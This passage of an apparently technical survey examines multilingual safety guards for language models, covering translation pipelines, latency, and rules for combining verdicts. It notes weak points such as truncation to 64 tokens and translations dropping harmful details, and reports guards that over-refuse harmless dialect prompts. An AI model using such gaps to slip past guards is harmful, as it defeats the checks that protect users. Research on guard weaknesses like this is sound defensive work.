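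The rise in false positives is harder to explain, since translators rarely make harmless sentences toxic. This translator was trained on answers to harmful requests, so it may tend to produce harmful-sounding English when it can't parse its input.

Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They suspect that stretching one model from about 50 languages to 132, with limited data, made it worse overall. The comparison with Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads the original text directly, also suggests that this particular translator is the weak point:

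| Language | X-Guard accuracy | Llama Guard 3 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard scored higher in four of the seven other languages, but its average over the seven was slightly lower (77.8% versus 79.3%). It did worst in French and Spanish, which good translators handle easily. Upadhayay and Behzadan propose letting the detector choose among specialized translators, one for each language. That should help, but it would also make a wrong language label more damaging.

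They also tested 100 sandwich prompts, half of them harmful, in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 8B 62%. With only 100 prompts, the true difference could be from about 9 to 33 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support any of the five languages, so the test favored X-Guard. Sandwich prompts are also easier than ones like the medicine question, because the language changes only between questions.

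### Sentra-Guard

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, translate every non-English prompt into English and then run three checks at the same time. One compares the prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts, another is a classifier trained on attacks, and the third is a general language model that estimates whether "harmful" or "safe" describes the text better. The system combines their scores as

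S = w₁ × P + w₂ × R + w₃ × Z

where P is the trained classifier's score, R the similarity score, Z the general model's score, and the w's are fixed weights. It blocks the prompt if S reaches a threshold and sends unclear cases to a human reviewer.

In tests with English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, Sentra-Guard detected between 94.3% and 99.5% of attacks, with false positive rates of at most 2.1%. For the same target model, detection was 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points lower in the other four languages than in English. Hasan and colleagues call the translation layer "critical to these results".

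The tests don't measure how much the translator contributes, because they only compare the whole system with having no guard at all. Isolating the translator's contribution would require running the same three checks on the untranslated prompts. The contribution is probably large, since the checks use models built for English, but multilingual models might do just as well without a translator.

A good test would also need a placebo, because a guard's verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger included one when they translated the requests given to AI agents. With Swahili requests, the guard ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts, 10.5 percentage points more than with the placebo.

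Hasan and colleagues also report that Sentra-Guard reliably detects mixed-language prompts, but their published scores cover only one language at a time. They warn that translation may not preserve the intent of heavily mixed text or text in low-resource languages. The five languages they tested are all widely spoken, so Sentra-Guard's scores are consistent with X-Guard's much lower average over 132 languages.

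### Multiplying the reliabilities

Suppose a pipeline identifies the language, restores the script, translates and then checks, and that it catches a harmful prompt only if all four steps work. The probability of this is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

where A to D stand for the four steps working, and P(B | A) is the probability that B works given that A did. If the steps fail independently, each term is simply that step's own reliability. With illustrative values of 93%, 80%, 90% and 97%, the result is

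0.93 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.65

Each step looks acceptable by itself, but the steps together lose about a third of the harmful prompts. These values are similar to some earlier results, such as 93% of words labeled correctly and about 80% of Hindi words restored. They are not a forecast, because some of those results count words and others count whole texts.

The product is useful for deciding what to improve:

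| Change to the pipeline | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Perfect safety classifier | 0.67 |
| Script restoration improves from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.73 |
| No script restoration, translation stays at 0.90 | 0.81 |

A perfect classifier would hardly help, since the classifier is already the most reliable step. Removing a weak step can help most. The last row assumes that the translator works as well on romanized text as on native script, but skipping restoration helps whenever the translator's reliability on romanized text exceeds the combined reliability of restoration and translation, 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A strong language model may well exceed that, since romanization reduced Gemini 3 Flash's translation scores only slightly in the Bangla dialect tests.

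#### When the steps don't fail independently

Errors in different steps can cluster in the same prompts, as wrongly converted words can, which reduces the total number of prompts that fail. At best, the other steps fail only on the 20% of prompts that script restoration gets wrong, and the chain works for 80%. At worst, no two errors fall on the same prompt, so the failure rates add up to 7% + 20% + 10% + 3% = 40% and the chain works for 60%. The 65% estimate, which assumes independent errors, is near the bottom of this range, so the real figure is probably higher if the four reliabilities are right.

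The accuracy measured for each step may not hold in a chain. Developers usually test each step on clean input, but in a chain a step receives the previous step's output. A translator tested on correct Devanagari may do worse on Devanagari with small spelling errors, even if the back-transliteration counts as successful.

#### When a later step repairs an error

The product also assumes that any early error makes the guard miss the prompt. In practice, a later step often repairs the damage, for instance when a translator turns Hindi mislabeled as Urdu into the right English. Recall is therefore

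q × g + (1 − q) × r

where q is the probability that all the steps before the guard work, g is the guard's recall on correct input, and r is its recall on harmful prompts that an earlier step has damaged. In the example, q is 0.93 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.67 and g is 0.97. If the guard still catches half of the damaged prompts, recall rises from 65% to about 81%.

Two errors can also cancel out. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026), Gemma 3 12B labeled 1,213 English safety prompts and their translations into 11 languages as harmful or harmless. The translation got a different label from the original in 7.4% of cases, but accuracy fell only from 88.7% in English to an average of about 86.8% across the translations. With two possible labels, every change either makes a correct label wrong or a wrong one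 correct, so these figures imply that about 4.7% of the labels became wrong and 2.7% became correct.

The same test shows why it is hard to tell which step in a chain caused an error. Gemma mislabeled 11.3% of the English prompts, which involved no translation, so a changed label doesn't prove that the translation was bad.

### How long the chain takes

The expected time that the pipeline adds to a request is

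E[T] = t(id) + p × (t(conv) + t(trans)) + t(check)

Here t(id) is the time to identify the language, p is the share of prompts that the pipeline converts, t(conv) is the time to restore the script, t(trans) is the time to translate, and t(check) is the time the guard takes to check the prompt. Every user waits for identification and the check, but only users whose prompts are converted wait for the middle steps.

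Language identification can be very fast. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), simple pattern matching took less than a millisecond, and looking up the scripts in a prompt is about as much work. A fastText classifier is similarly quick, but the more accurate methods for romanized or mixed text can take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per sentence.

Guards are fast too. On a single A100 GPU, *BabelSafe* reports 21 milliseconds per prompt for DuoGuard-1.5B, 53 for Llama Guard 3 1B and 111 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Smaller classifiers that only output a label can be faster. For texts of 1,024 tokens, *Opir* (2026) reports a median latency of 16 milliseconds for a small multilingual guard and 98 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

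*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard built to meet a strict time limit. At loads of 5 to 50 requests per second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds. The guard outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all its time processing the prompt. It also stores the processed form of its fixed instructions to avoid processing them again for every request. X-Guard's classifier writes several sentences before its label, so each check takes many more generation steps.

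Adding up component times tends to underestimate the real delay. In one configuration of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the components took 38 milliseconds in total, but the average request took 53 milliseconds and the slowest 1% took at least 326. A chain with more components has more places where a request can be delayed.

#### Translation is the slow step

A search found no live timings for a compact translator such as NLLB running in front of a guard on stated hardware, though Sentra-Guard seems to offer one, reporting an average of 47 milliseconds on an older Tesla T4 GPU. With the same target model, prompts in other languages took only 2 to 6 milliseconds longer than English ones, which would mean that translation adds almost no delay.

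One of the three checks in Hasan and colleagues' system uses a model called BART-MNLI, and a BART-MNLI classifier took 385 milliseconds when they ran it alone for comparison. Running the checks at the same time saves time, but the system still has to wait for the slowest one. The 47-millisecond figure must therefore leave out part of the system, unless the two measurements used very different setups.

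For large language models, Al Sahili and colleagues timed five translators on 14 items each, from English into Thai. They also checked how many of 70 outputs were complete and correctly formatted:

| Translator | Median time per item | Cost per 1,000 items | Well-formed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.2 s | $0.21 | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 s | $6.51 | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.4 s | $5.85 | 100% |
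| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 s | $4.33 | 98.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.9 s | $4.20 | 97.1% |

A smaller model can be slower than a larger one. GPT-5-mini took three times as long as GPT-5.1 because it generated about 1,500 reasoning tokens per item, while GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning. In a live pipeline, switching off reasoning may therefore reduce delay more than choosing a small model.

These times come from preparing a dataset offline, where speed mattered little. The items included long conversations and math problems, and the models had to return them in a structured format. A one-line question would take much less time and cost less. The models are also a generation or more old, so the table shows what makes translation slow more reliably than what it costs today.

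The figures are still useful for trying out the formula. The next table assumes that identification takes 5 milliseconds, the safety check takes 25, and 20% of prompts need conversion. The 0.4 seconds for a compact converter and translator together is a guess. The other two rows are for systems that translate romanized text directly.

| Conversion method | Wait for an English prompt | Wait for a converted prompt | Average |
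|---|---|---|---|
| Compact models (0.4 s, assumed) | 0.03 s | 0.43 s | 0.11 s |
| GPT-5.1 (3.4 s) | 0.03 s | 3.43 s | 0.71 s |
| GPT-5-mini (10.9 s) | 0.03 s | 10.93 s | 2.21 s |

The average delay doesn't reflect what individual users experience. With GPT-5.1, four users in five notice no delay, while the customer who asks the medicine question waits more than three seconds. The average also depends heavily on who uses the service. If 56% of prompts needed conversion, which is the share of romanized messages in the Indian maternal health service, the average with GPT-5.1 would rise from 0.71 to 1.93 seconds.

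The cost grows in the same way. At the prices in the table, translating 20% of a million prompts would cost $1,170 with GPT-5.1 and $42 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But Flash-Lite failed to return a well-formed translation for about one item in six, and a live pipeline would have to retry, block or pass each prompt that failed this way.

#### Long prompts

A translator generates its version of the prompt one token at a time, so longer text takes longer to translate. GPT-5-mini took a median of 42.7 seconds for each long conversation. A guard that outputs a single token is much faster because a model can process many input tokens at once. Translation therefore accounts for an even larger share of the delay when prompts are long.

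Systems limit the problem in different ways. Persona Guardrail rejects prompts above a length limit before they reach the GPU, and this affected 2.1% of its production traffic. Sentra-Guard cuts every prompt to 64 tokens after translation, which keeps the checks fast but leaves the rest of the prompt unchecked. A pipeline could instead split the text into passages and translate them in parallel, but this could separate a request from the context that makes it harmful.

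#### Working while the check runs

In a serial design, the target model starts only after the guard has approved the prompt, so the user waits for the full chain. In a parallel design, the target model starts immediately and the application holds back its answer until the verdict arrives. The extra wait is then

max(0, T − F)

where T is the time for the chain and F is the time the target model needs to produce the beginning of its answer. If F is 0.5 seconds, the compact chain with T = 0.43 adds no wait at all. The GPT-5.1 chain still adds 2.9 seconds.

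The parallel design wastes computing power on every answer that the guard then blocks. If the target model can use tools, the application also has to hold back the model's actions until the guard finishes, because it can't undo an email already sent. The design works only if the target model answers the original prompt, since a model that needs the translation has to wait for the translator.

A guard can also check the answer while the target model writes it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents such a guard and measures its delay as the number of tokens the target model produces before the guard detects unsafe content. The user waits very little, but might see the start of a harmful answer. The guard also still has to handle the user's language when the model answers in it.

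### Translating only when the model seems confused

The largest term in the formula is usually p × t(trans), so a pipeline can save time by translating fewer prompts. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested this on math and science questions in ten languages. Their selective translation method adds an English translation only when a detector indicates that the model has misunderstood the question.

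The detector's training labels came from running each question through the model twice, once in the original language and once with a correct English translation inserted at the start of the model's reasoning. A question counted as misunderstood if the model failed the first time and succeeded the second. The detector is a small neural network that learns to predict this label from the model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning.

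The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with GPT-4.1 as the translator:

| Test | No translation | Selective | Everything translated | Share translated selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, all ten languages | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 19.3% |
| Math, Swahili only | 29.3% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| Science, all ten languages | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.5% | 20.8% |

Selective translation achieved most of the possible gain on the math questions with about a fifth of the translations, but less than half of the possible gain on the science questions. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, translating everything lowered math accuracy in seven of the ten languages, including Korean and Bengali, and selective translation had the higher average accuracy (88.9% versus 87.9%).

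The time saved was smaller than these shares suggest. On an RTX 6000 Ada GPU, the detector took less than 0.01 seconds per question, but selective translation increased the average time by 35% on the math questions and 41% on the science questions. When the model misinterprets a question, it has to finish reasoning about the original before starting again with the translation. A language identifier runs before the model starts reasoning, but it can't detect whether the model could have handled the question without a translation.

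Nobody seems to have tested selective translation in a safety check, where it would be harder to use. In a math test, a misunderstanding that the detector misses leads to a wrong answer, but in a safety check it can let a harmful prompt through. The detector also depends on the model's reasoning. Kang and colleagues tried a signal based only on how improbable the question's wording was to the model. For Qwen3-4B, this worked no better than random guesses based on how often the model misunderstood each language.

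However, the detector doesn't need the complete reasoning. After only the first 512 tokens, it was good enough to raise average math accuracy to 86.5%. This would suit a guard that reasons before its verdict, as X-Guard does, but not one that outputs a single token.

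## Replacing the prompt or checking several versions of it

Once a pipeline has a normalized copy of a prompt, its developers have to decide which model reads it. They can choose among three designs, shown here for the medicine question:

| Design | The guard reads | The target model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Guard-only | My medicine has expired, can I still take it? | Meri dawai expire ho gayi hai, can I still take it? |
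| Replacement | My medicine has expired, can I still take it? | My medicine has expired, can I still take it? |
| Multi-version | The original, the version with restored Devanagari, and the English translation | Meri dawai expire ho gayi hai, can I still take it? |

In the guard-only design, the target model receives the customer's original words, so it can reply in the same mix of Hindi and English, and a bad translation does no harm unless it changes the guard's verdict. But if the translation loses a harmful detail, the guard approves a prompt that still contains that detail when it reaches the target model, and attackers can exploit this mismatch.

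Developers also have to decide how much of a longer conversation to translate. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that translating only the user's request could drastically change a guard's verdicts. TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, blocked 12% of the steps that followed an English request for a hotel in Paris, but 92% of the same steps after they translated the request into Turkish. TS-Guard and Claude Sonnet 5 changed more verdicts where the agent's own reasoning restated the request in English, perhaps because the two languages looked inconsistent. Some other guards showed the opposite pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, a pipeline that translates only the latest message into English and leaves the earlier ones in Hindi may create a similar inconsistency.

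### When the copy also replaces the prompt

If the converted prompt replaces the original, the guard and the target model read the same text. When the translator turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the target model answers the harmless one. But every conversion error also affects the answer. Suppose a customer types "dawai km kar sakta hoon?" to ask whether they can take less of a medicine, and the converter reads "km" as "kilometer". If only the guard reads the converted text, the target model can still give a useful answer, but with replacement it gets a question about distances. The target model also tends to reply in English when the prompt is replaced, so the service has to translate the answer back.

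Even a correct translation can make the answer worse. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu et al., 2026) contains 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 regions, such as which flowers suit a local festival. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48% correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English translation. Reviewers had checked the translations, so gross errors are an unlikely cause. Lin and colleagues suspect that the original wording carries cultural context that is lost in English. They chose questions that depend on local knowledge, so translation would probably do less harm to the answer to the medicine question.

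Replacing the prompt with an English translation can help a lot when the target model reads the original language poorly. *BYOL* (2026) reports that translating questions from Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, into English raised accuracy by 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for GPT-5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) found a larger gain for a Llama model, whose accuracy on Romanian claims rose from 17.89% to 50.53% after translation. That was still far below its 80% on the English versions.

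*No One Fits All* (2026) describes a classifier that learned when to translate a question before answering it. The classifier chose translation most often where translation quality was lowest. This makes sense because translators are worst in languages with little text, and the target model is often even worse at reading those languages directly. A service could therefore replace Inuktitut prompts with translations and keep Hindi prompts as written.

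Replacing a mixed-language prompt with a native-script version is riskier than replacing it with an English translation. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) compared accuracy on factual questions in English, in Indian languages in their native scripts, and in code-mixed form. Code-mixed accuracy was within about 0.05 of English on average, while native-script accuracy was as much as 0.50 lower than English. The code-mixed questions also contain English words, so script alone may not explain the gap. But rewriting a mixed prompt entirely in Devanagari could make the prompt harder for the target model to answer.

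### Combining the verdicts

The multi-version design leaves the target model's prompt unchanged and gives the guard several versions to check. There is some evidence that extra versions help a model interpret the text. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of work on code-mixed text, reports that giving a model the native and romanized scripts together improves classification. If the guard scores each version separately, however, the pipeline needs a rule for combining the results.

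The most cautious rule blocks the prompt if any version gets flagged. Suppose each of k checks has recall r and false positive rate f, and their errors are independent, so that an error in one says nothing about the others. Then

- combined recall = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ
- combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

because a prompt passes only if every check passes it. For checks with a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.05, different rules give:

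| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Block if either of two flags | 0.91 | 0.0975 |
| Block only if both of two flag | 0.49 | 0.0025 |
| Block if any of three flags | 0.973 | 0.143 |
| Block if at least two of three flag | 0.784 | 0.007 |

Blocking a prompt when either of two versions is flagged raises both recall and the false positive rate. The rarer harmful prompts are, the more harmless ones are blocked for each extra harmful one caught. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the second check catches 21 more of them and wrongly blocks about 470 more harmless ones. The service could also have raised recall by lowering the threshold on a single check, so the extra version is worth checking only if it catches more harmful prompts at the same false positive rate.

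The majority rule looks best in the table because it improves both rates, which depends on the checks making independent errors. Checks that share a model rarely do. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested the same rules on an unrelated task, identifying members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Three classifiers built on one model were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94.3% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time, one point better than the best single classifier.

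Versions of a prompt usually go to the same guard, so the guard's errors on them overlap too. If the guard treats every question about medicines as suspicious, it will flag the medicine question in all three versions. If it doesn't recognize a certain kind of harm, translating the prompt won't help. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that the false positive rate of an any-flag rule lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of the rates. For the two checks above, the false positive rate would be between 0.05 and 0.10, and by the same reasoning, recall could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1. The extra version helps most when the guard misses the original for a reason that the conversion removes, such as an unfamiliar script.

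A majority vote also works poorly when the versions differ in quality, which is the usual reason for normalizing. If recall is 0.4 on a romanized original, 0.5 on a rough Devanagari version and 0.7 on the English translation, a majority vote flags only 55% of harmful prompts even when the errors are independent, while the English check alone flags 70%. Majority voting suits methods such as *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which creates several rewordings of similar quality.

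*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) used the any-flag rule earlier, with a guarantee, against attackers who append meaningless tokens to a harmful prompt. The defense removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit, and blocks the prompt if a filter flags any of the shortened versions. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of those versions is the original harmful prompt. A filter that catches 92% of plain harmful prompts therefore lets the defense catch at least 92% of the extended ones.

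With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens removed, the procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts, though Kumar and colleagues note that this share falls as the filter checks more versions. Normalization offers no such guarantee, because the translation of a mixed prompt may not be a sentence that the guard would flag.

### Averaging, learning the weights, or asking for a review

Averaging the scores is less strict than blocking a prompt when any version is flagged. Suppose the guard gives a harmful prompt 0.2 in its romanized form, 0.3 in Devanagari and 0.9 in English, where higher means more harmful. The average is 0.47, so with a threshold of 0.5 the prompt passes, even though the English version, the only one the guard handles well, scored 0.9. Averaging does keep a harmless prompt from being blocked when a single bad translation gets a high score.

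Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found a similar weakness when they used averages to train guards. They reworded model answers in English and trained each guard to give all versions of an answer the same score. When that score was the average, the guards became more consistent but tended to call everything safe, and accuracy on a standard test fell by a relative 0.7% for larger guards and 1.3% for smaller ones. When the target leaned toward the less safe scores if a few versions looked unusually safe, accuracy rose by a relative 2.8% and 2.4%, or about 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points. A pipeline that averages scores at run time, rather than in training, might behave differently.

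A classifier trained on all versions together can learn how much weight to give each one. For example, it might learn to discount a low score on a romanized original when the English version scores high. Training it requires labeled prompts in every written form, and it can pick up quirks of its training data. Its accuracy also depends on the converter, so developers would have to retest it whenever they changed the translator.

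Disagreement between versions can itself be a useful signal. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, trained a hate-speech classifier on English and tested it on 3,017 comments, each in English and in a Tamil-English mix. Two thresholds on the score decided whether the system allowed a comment, flagged it or sent it to a human reviewer. They then added a rule that sends a comment to review if its two versions get different decisions, and compared it with sending every low-confidence decision to review:

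| Method, on the mixed comments | Hateful comments allowed | Harmless comments flagged | All comments sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds only | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Review if confidence is low | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Review if the versions disagree | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

The disagreement rule reduced both kinds of error and added about six points to the review load. However, the second version was the original English comment, which a program had converted into the mixed one, so the system in effect had a perfect translation. A real translator would make errors, causing more disagreements and reviews. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also warn that the extra delay may fall mostly on communities that mix languages.

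A chatbot rarely has a human reviewer while the user waits, so "review" often amounts to a refusal. Error rates that leave out reviewed prompts can therefore make a guard look better than it is. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter for attacks on models that use tools. By one way of counting, the filter had a recall of 94.77% and a false positive rate of 11.70%, but it sent 68.5% of all traffic for review.

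### BanglaVeilGuard

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, built and tested a multi-version guard for Bangla. Their data covers six written forms: standard Bangla, romanized Bangla, "Banglish" (romanized Bangla with English nouns), Bengali script with English nouns, misspelled or "noisy" Bangla, and regional dialect. The guard works from five views of each prompt:

| View | Content |
|---|---|
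| Original | The prompt exactly as the user typed it |
| Unicode-normalized | Standard forms of characters, digits, punctuation and spacing, without invisible characters |
| Romanized hints | The normalized text with Bengali-script hints for common romanized words |
| Code-mix | The normalized text divided into Bangla, Latin, mixed, numeric and symbolic tokens |
| Noisy-canonical | The normalized text with standard spellings for frequent misspellings and colloquial forms |

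None of the views is a translation, and the hints cover only common words, so this normalizes the prompt much less than full back-transliteration does. For example, a hint for the romanized word "amar" ("my") would be আমার.

The guard turns the views into numbers. It counts sequences of three to six characters and of one or two words, giving less weight to sequences that are common everywhere. It adds features such as the prompt's length, the proportions of Bangla and Latin letters, and labels for the script and written form. These numbers form a vector φ(x), and a logistic classifier calculates

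p(y | x) = softmax(W φ(x) + b)

where y is one of three labels: unsafe, safe, or safe-sensitive (a harmless request on a delicate subject). W and b are learned weights, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The guard then applies these rules in order:

1. Refuse if p(unsafe) is at least 0.43.
2. Review if 1 minus the highest of the three probabilities is at least 0.45.
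3. Otherwise allow, and pass the original prompt to the target model.

In the tests, a prompt marked "review" never reached the target model, and the user got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability of 0.45 for safe, 0.45 for safe-sensitive and 0.10 for unsafe, the guard stops it because the highest probability is only 0.45, even though the combined probability that the prompt is harmless is 0.90.

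Hassan and Hossain trained the classifier on 1,664 prompts, chose the thresholds on another 348 and held out 354 for testing, 204 of them unsafe. They compared it with two existing guards:

| Guard | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 55.2% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron-SG-8B | 41.7% | 35.6% |

They also ran target models with and without BanglaVeilGuard in front of them:

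| Target model | ASR without guard | ASR with guard | Over-refusal without guard | Over-refusal with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TigerLLM-1B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| BanglaLLama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 43.3% |
| TituLLM-3B | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 42.2% |

The guard stopped most unsafe prompts, but it also refused about two in five harmless ones. Over-refusal depended strongly on how the prompt was written:

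| Written form | TigerLLM-1B | Claude Opus 4.8 | BanglaLLama-3.2-3B | TituLLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bangla | 33.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Romanized | 26.7% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Banglish | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Code-mixed | 35.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Noisy | 43.3% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Dialect | 60.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Romanized prompts fared no worse than standard ones, but most harmless requests in regional dialects were refused. Hassan and Hossain think the guard treats dialect as uncertain. The training data may be part of the reason. Four of the other forms were made by applying rules to the same standard Bangla prompts, so the classifier saw many requests in several spellings. The dialect prompts come from a separate hate-speech dataset.

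### How much of BanglaVeilGuard's result comes from normalization

The test was smaller than it appears. A recall of 88.5% is impossible with 204 unsafe prompts, since catching 180 would give 88.2% and catching 181 would give 88.7%, but it matches 85 out of 96. The other guards' figures and most of the published confidence intervals also fit 96 unsafe and 90 harmless prompts, or 16 unsafe and 15 harmless for each written form. Only the guarded TigerLLM-1B run seems to have used all 354 prompts. The lead over Qwen3Guard, which caught 53 of the 96, is still too large to be chance. The 73.3% figure for dialect, however, is 11 out of 15 prompts. It appears three times because the same guard screened the same prompts for three target models, so it is one measurement.

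Sending uncertain prompts to review seems to have stopped five more unsafe prompts and 20 more harmless ones. TituLLM never refused a prompt by itself, so all the refusals came from the guard, which stopped 90 of the 96 unsafe prompts and 38 of the 90 harmless ones. The published recall and false positive rate correspond to stopping 85 unsafe prompts and 18 harmless ones. With reviews included, recall was 94% and the false positive rate was 42%, more than double the published 20.0%.

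The reduction in ASR is probably overstated, because the rates without the guard are too high. A program searched each answer for typical refusal phrases and counted an unsafe prompt as a success if it found none, so irrelevant or incoherent answers also counted as successes. Claude's answers were limited to 128 tokens and often reached the limit, so some may have been cut off before a refusal appeared. Hassan and Hossain call Claude's 93.8% surprising and mention this as a possible cause.

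Some of the labels are doubtful too. One prompt labeled unsafe is a question about the model's security measures against prompt-leaking attacks, which try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Even a polite, harmless answer would count as a successful attack.

The comparison with the other guards also gives BanglaVeilGuard an advantage. Its training prompts came from the same sources as the test prompts, and the same rules produced the romanized, mixed and misspelled versions of both. The classifier also received the correct label for each prompt's written form. In a live service, a language identifier would have to predict that label, and would sometimes get it wrong.

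No experiment removes any of the five views, so the results don't show whether normalization helped. One could test this by training the same logistic classifier on the original prompts alone, in all six written forms, and comparing it with the full version. The small classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on three written forms of Bangla missed very few unsafe prompts, so suitable training data could explain much of BanglaVeilGuard's gain.

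## What normalization costs ordinary users

Standard English prompts skip the conversion steps, so most errors in those steps affect people who write romanized, mixed or dialectal text. Many of them normally type this way, but a guard that treats unfamiliar writing as a warning sign can't distinguish them from people disguising harmful requests. BanglaVeilGuard, for example, refused up to 73.3% of harmless dialect prompts. A service that blocks every language outside an approved list refuses harmless prompts in those languages by design.

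### Romanized messages in a health service

The best evidence on how many people this affects comes from *Script Gap*, which studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian nonprofit that advises pregnant women and new mothers. In a sample of 3,153 messages, 56% were romanized. The share was more than 80% in Hindi and 73% in Telugu, compared with 39% to 45% in Marathi, Nepali and Kannada. The overall share may differ across the whole service because the researchers drew the sample to cover every language and message length.

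The study tested language models on triage, not refusals. The models labeled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or "insufficient information". The table shows the average error rates of the four best models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Error | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency labeled "insufficient information" | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
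| Non-emergency labeled emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Emergency labeled "insufficient information" | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency labeled non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |

Both errors on non-emergencies were about twice as common in romanized messages as in native script. One user asked in romanized Hindi what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy, and GPT-4o labeled the message too vague. It handled nearly the same question in Marathi script correctly.

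People who choose different scripts may also write different messages. English messages got the "insufficient information" label more often than native-script ones, so script can't be the only cause of the differences in labeling. To hold the content constant, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into both scripts of six languages. The average F1 was still 5.4 points lower for the romanized versions. A gap of about four points remained even when, according to another model's ratings, the triage model had interpreted both versions correctly.

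The study estimates nearly 2 million extra triage errors at the nonprofit. It gets this figure by multiplying the 41 million people the nonprofit has reached since 2014 by the 56% share and an average performance loss of 8.6%. The calculation assumes that all of them would message such a system, so the figure illustrates the scale and is not a forecast.

Normalization raised F1 on the romanized messages. When GPT-4o converted them to native script, F1 rose from 75.9 to 80.1 for GPT-4o and from 70.5 to 78.0 for Qwen3-80B. This conversion worked much better than the letter-by-letter table did for Bangla dialects, probably because GPT-4o can use context. Translating the romanized messages to English helped slightly less. But translating the native-script messages to English lowered F1 by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Qwen3-80B. A pipeline that translates every message to English would therefore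 make the service slightly worse for users whose messages the models already handled well.

### How a harmless prompt goes wrong

A translator can introduce an alarming word that the user never wrote. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper behind the NLLB translator, calls this added toxicity and attributes it to mistranslated or invented words. In Hindi, for example, "jhadu maarna" means to sweep the floor, but "maarna" by itself means to hit or kill. A translator that renders the phrase word by word could make a sentence about housework sound violent. Such errors seem to be rare with good translators on ordinary text, but may be more common with weak ones such as X-Guard's.

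Names can cause the same problem. *No Language Left Behind* lists mistranslated names among the most serious translation errors, along with wrong numbers and reversed meanings. The Turkish name Savaş also means "war". If someone writes the name in lowercase and asks whether savaş is coming today, the guard may receive a question about an approaching war.

Safety checks can wrongly flag quotations because people often repeat harmful words to report or oppose them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that a small version of Qwen3Guard flagged 64% to 66% of counter-speech (text that argues against hateful comments). It also flagged 40% to 50% of harmless contrast cases in ten languages. These tests involved no translation, so users already risk being wrongly flagged, and a translator that drops quotation marks or irony would increase that risk.

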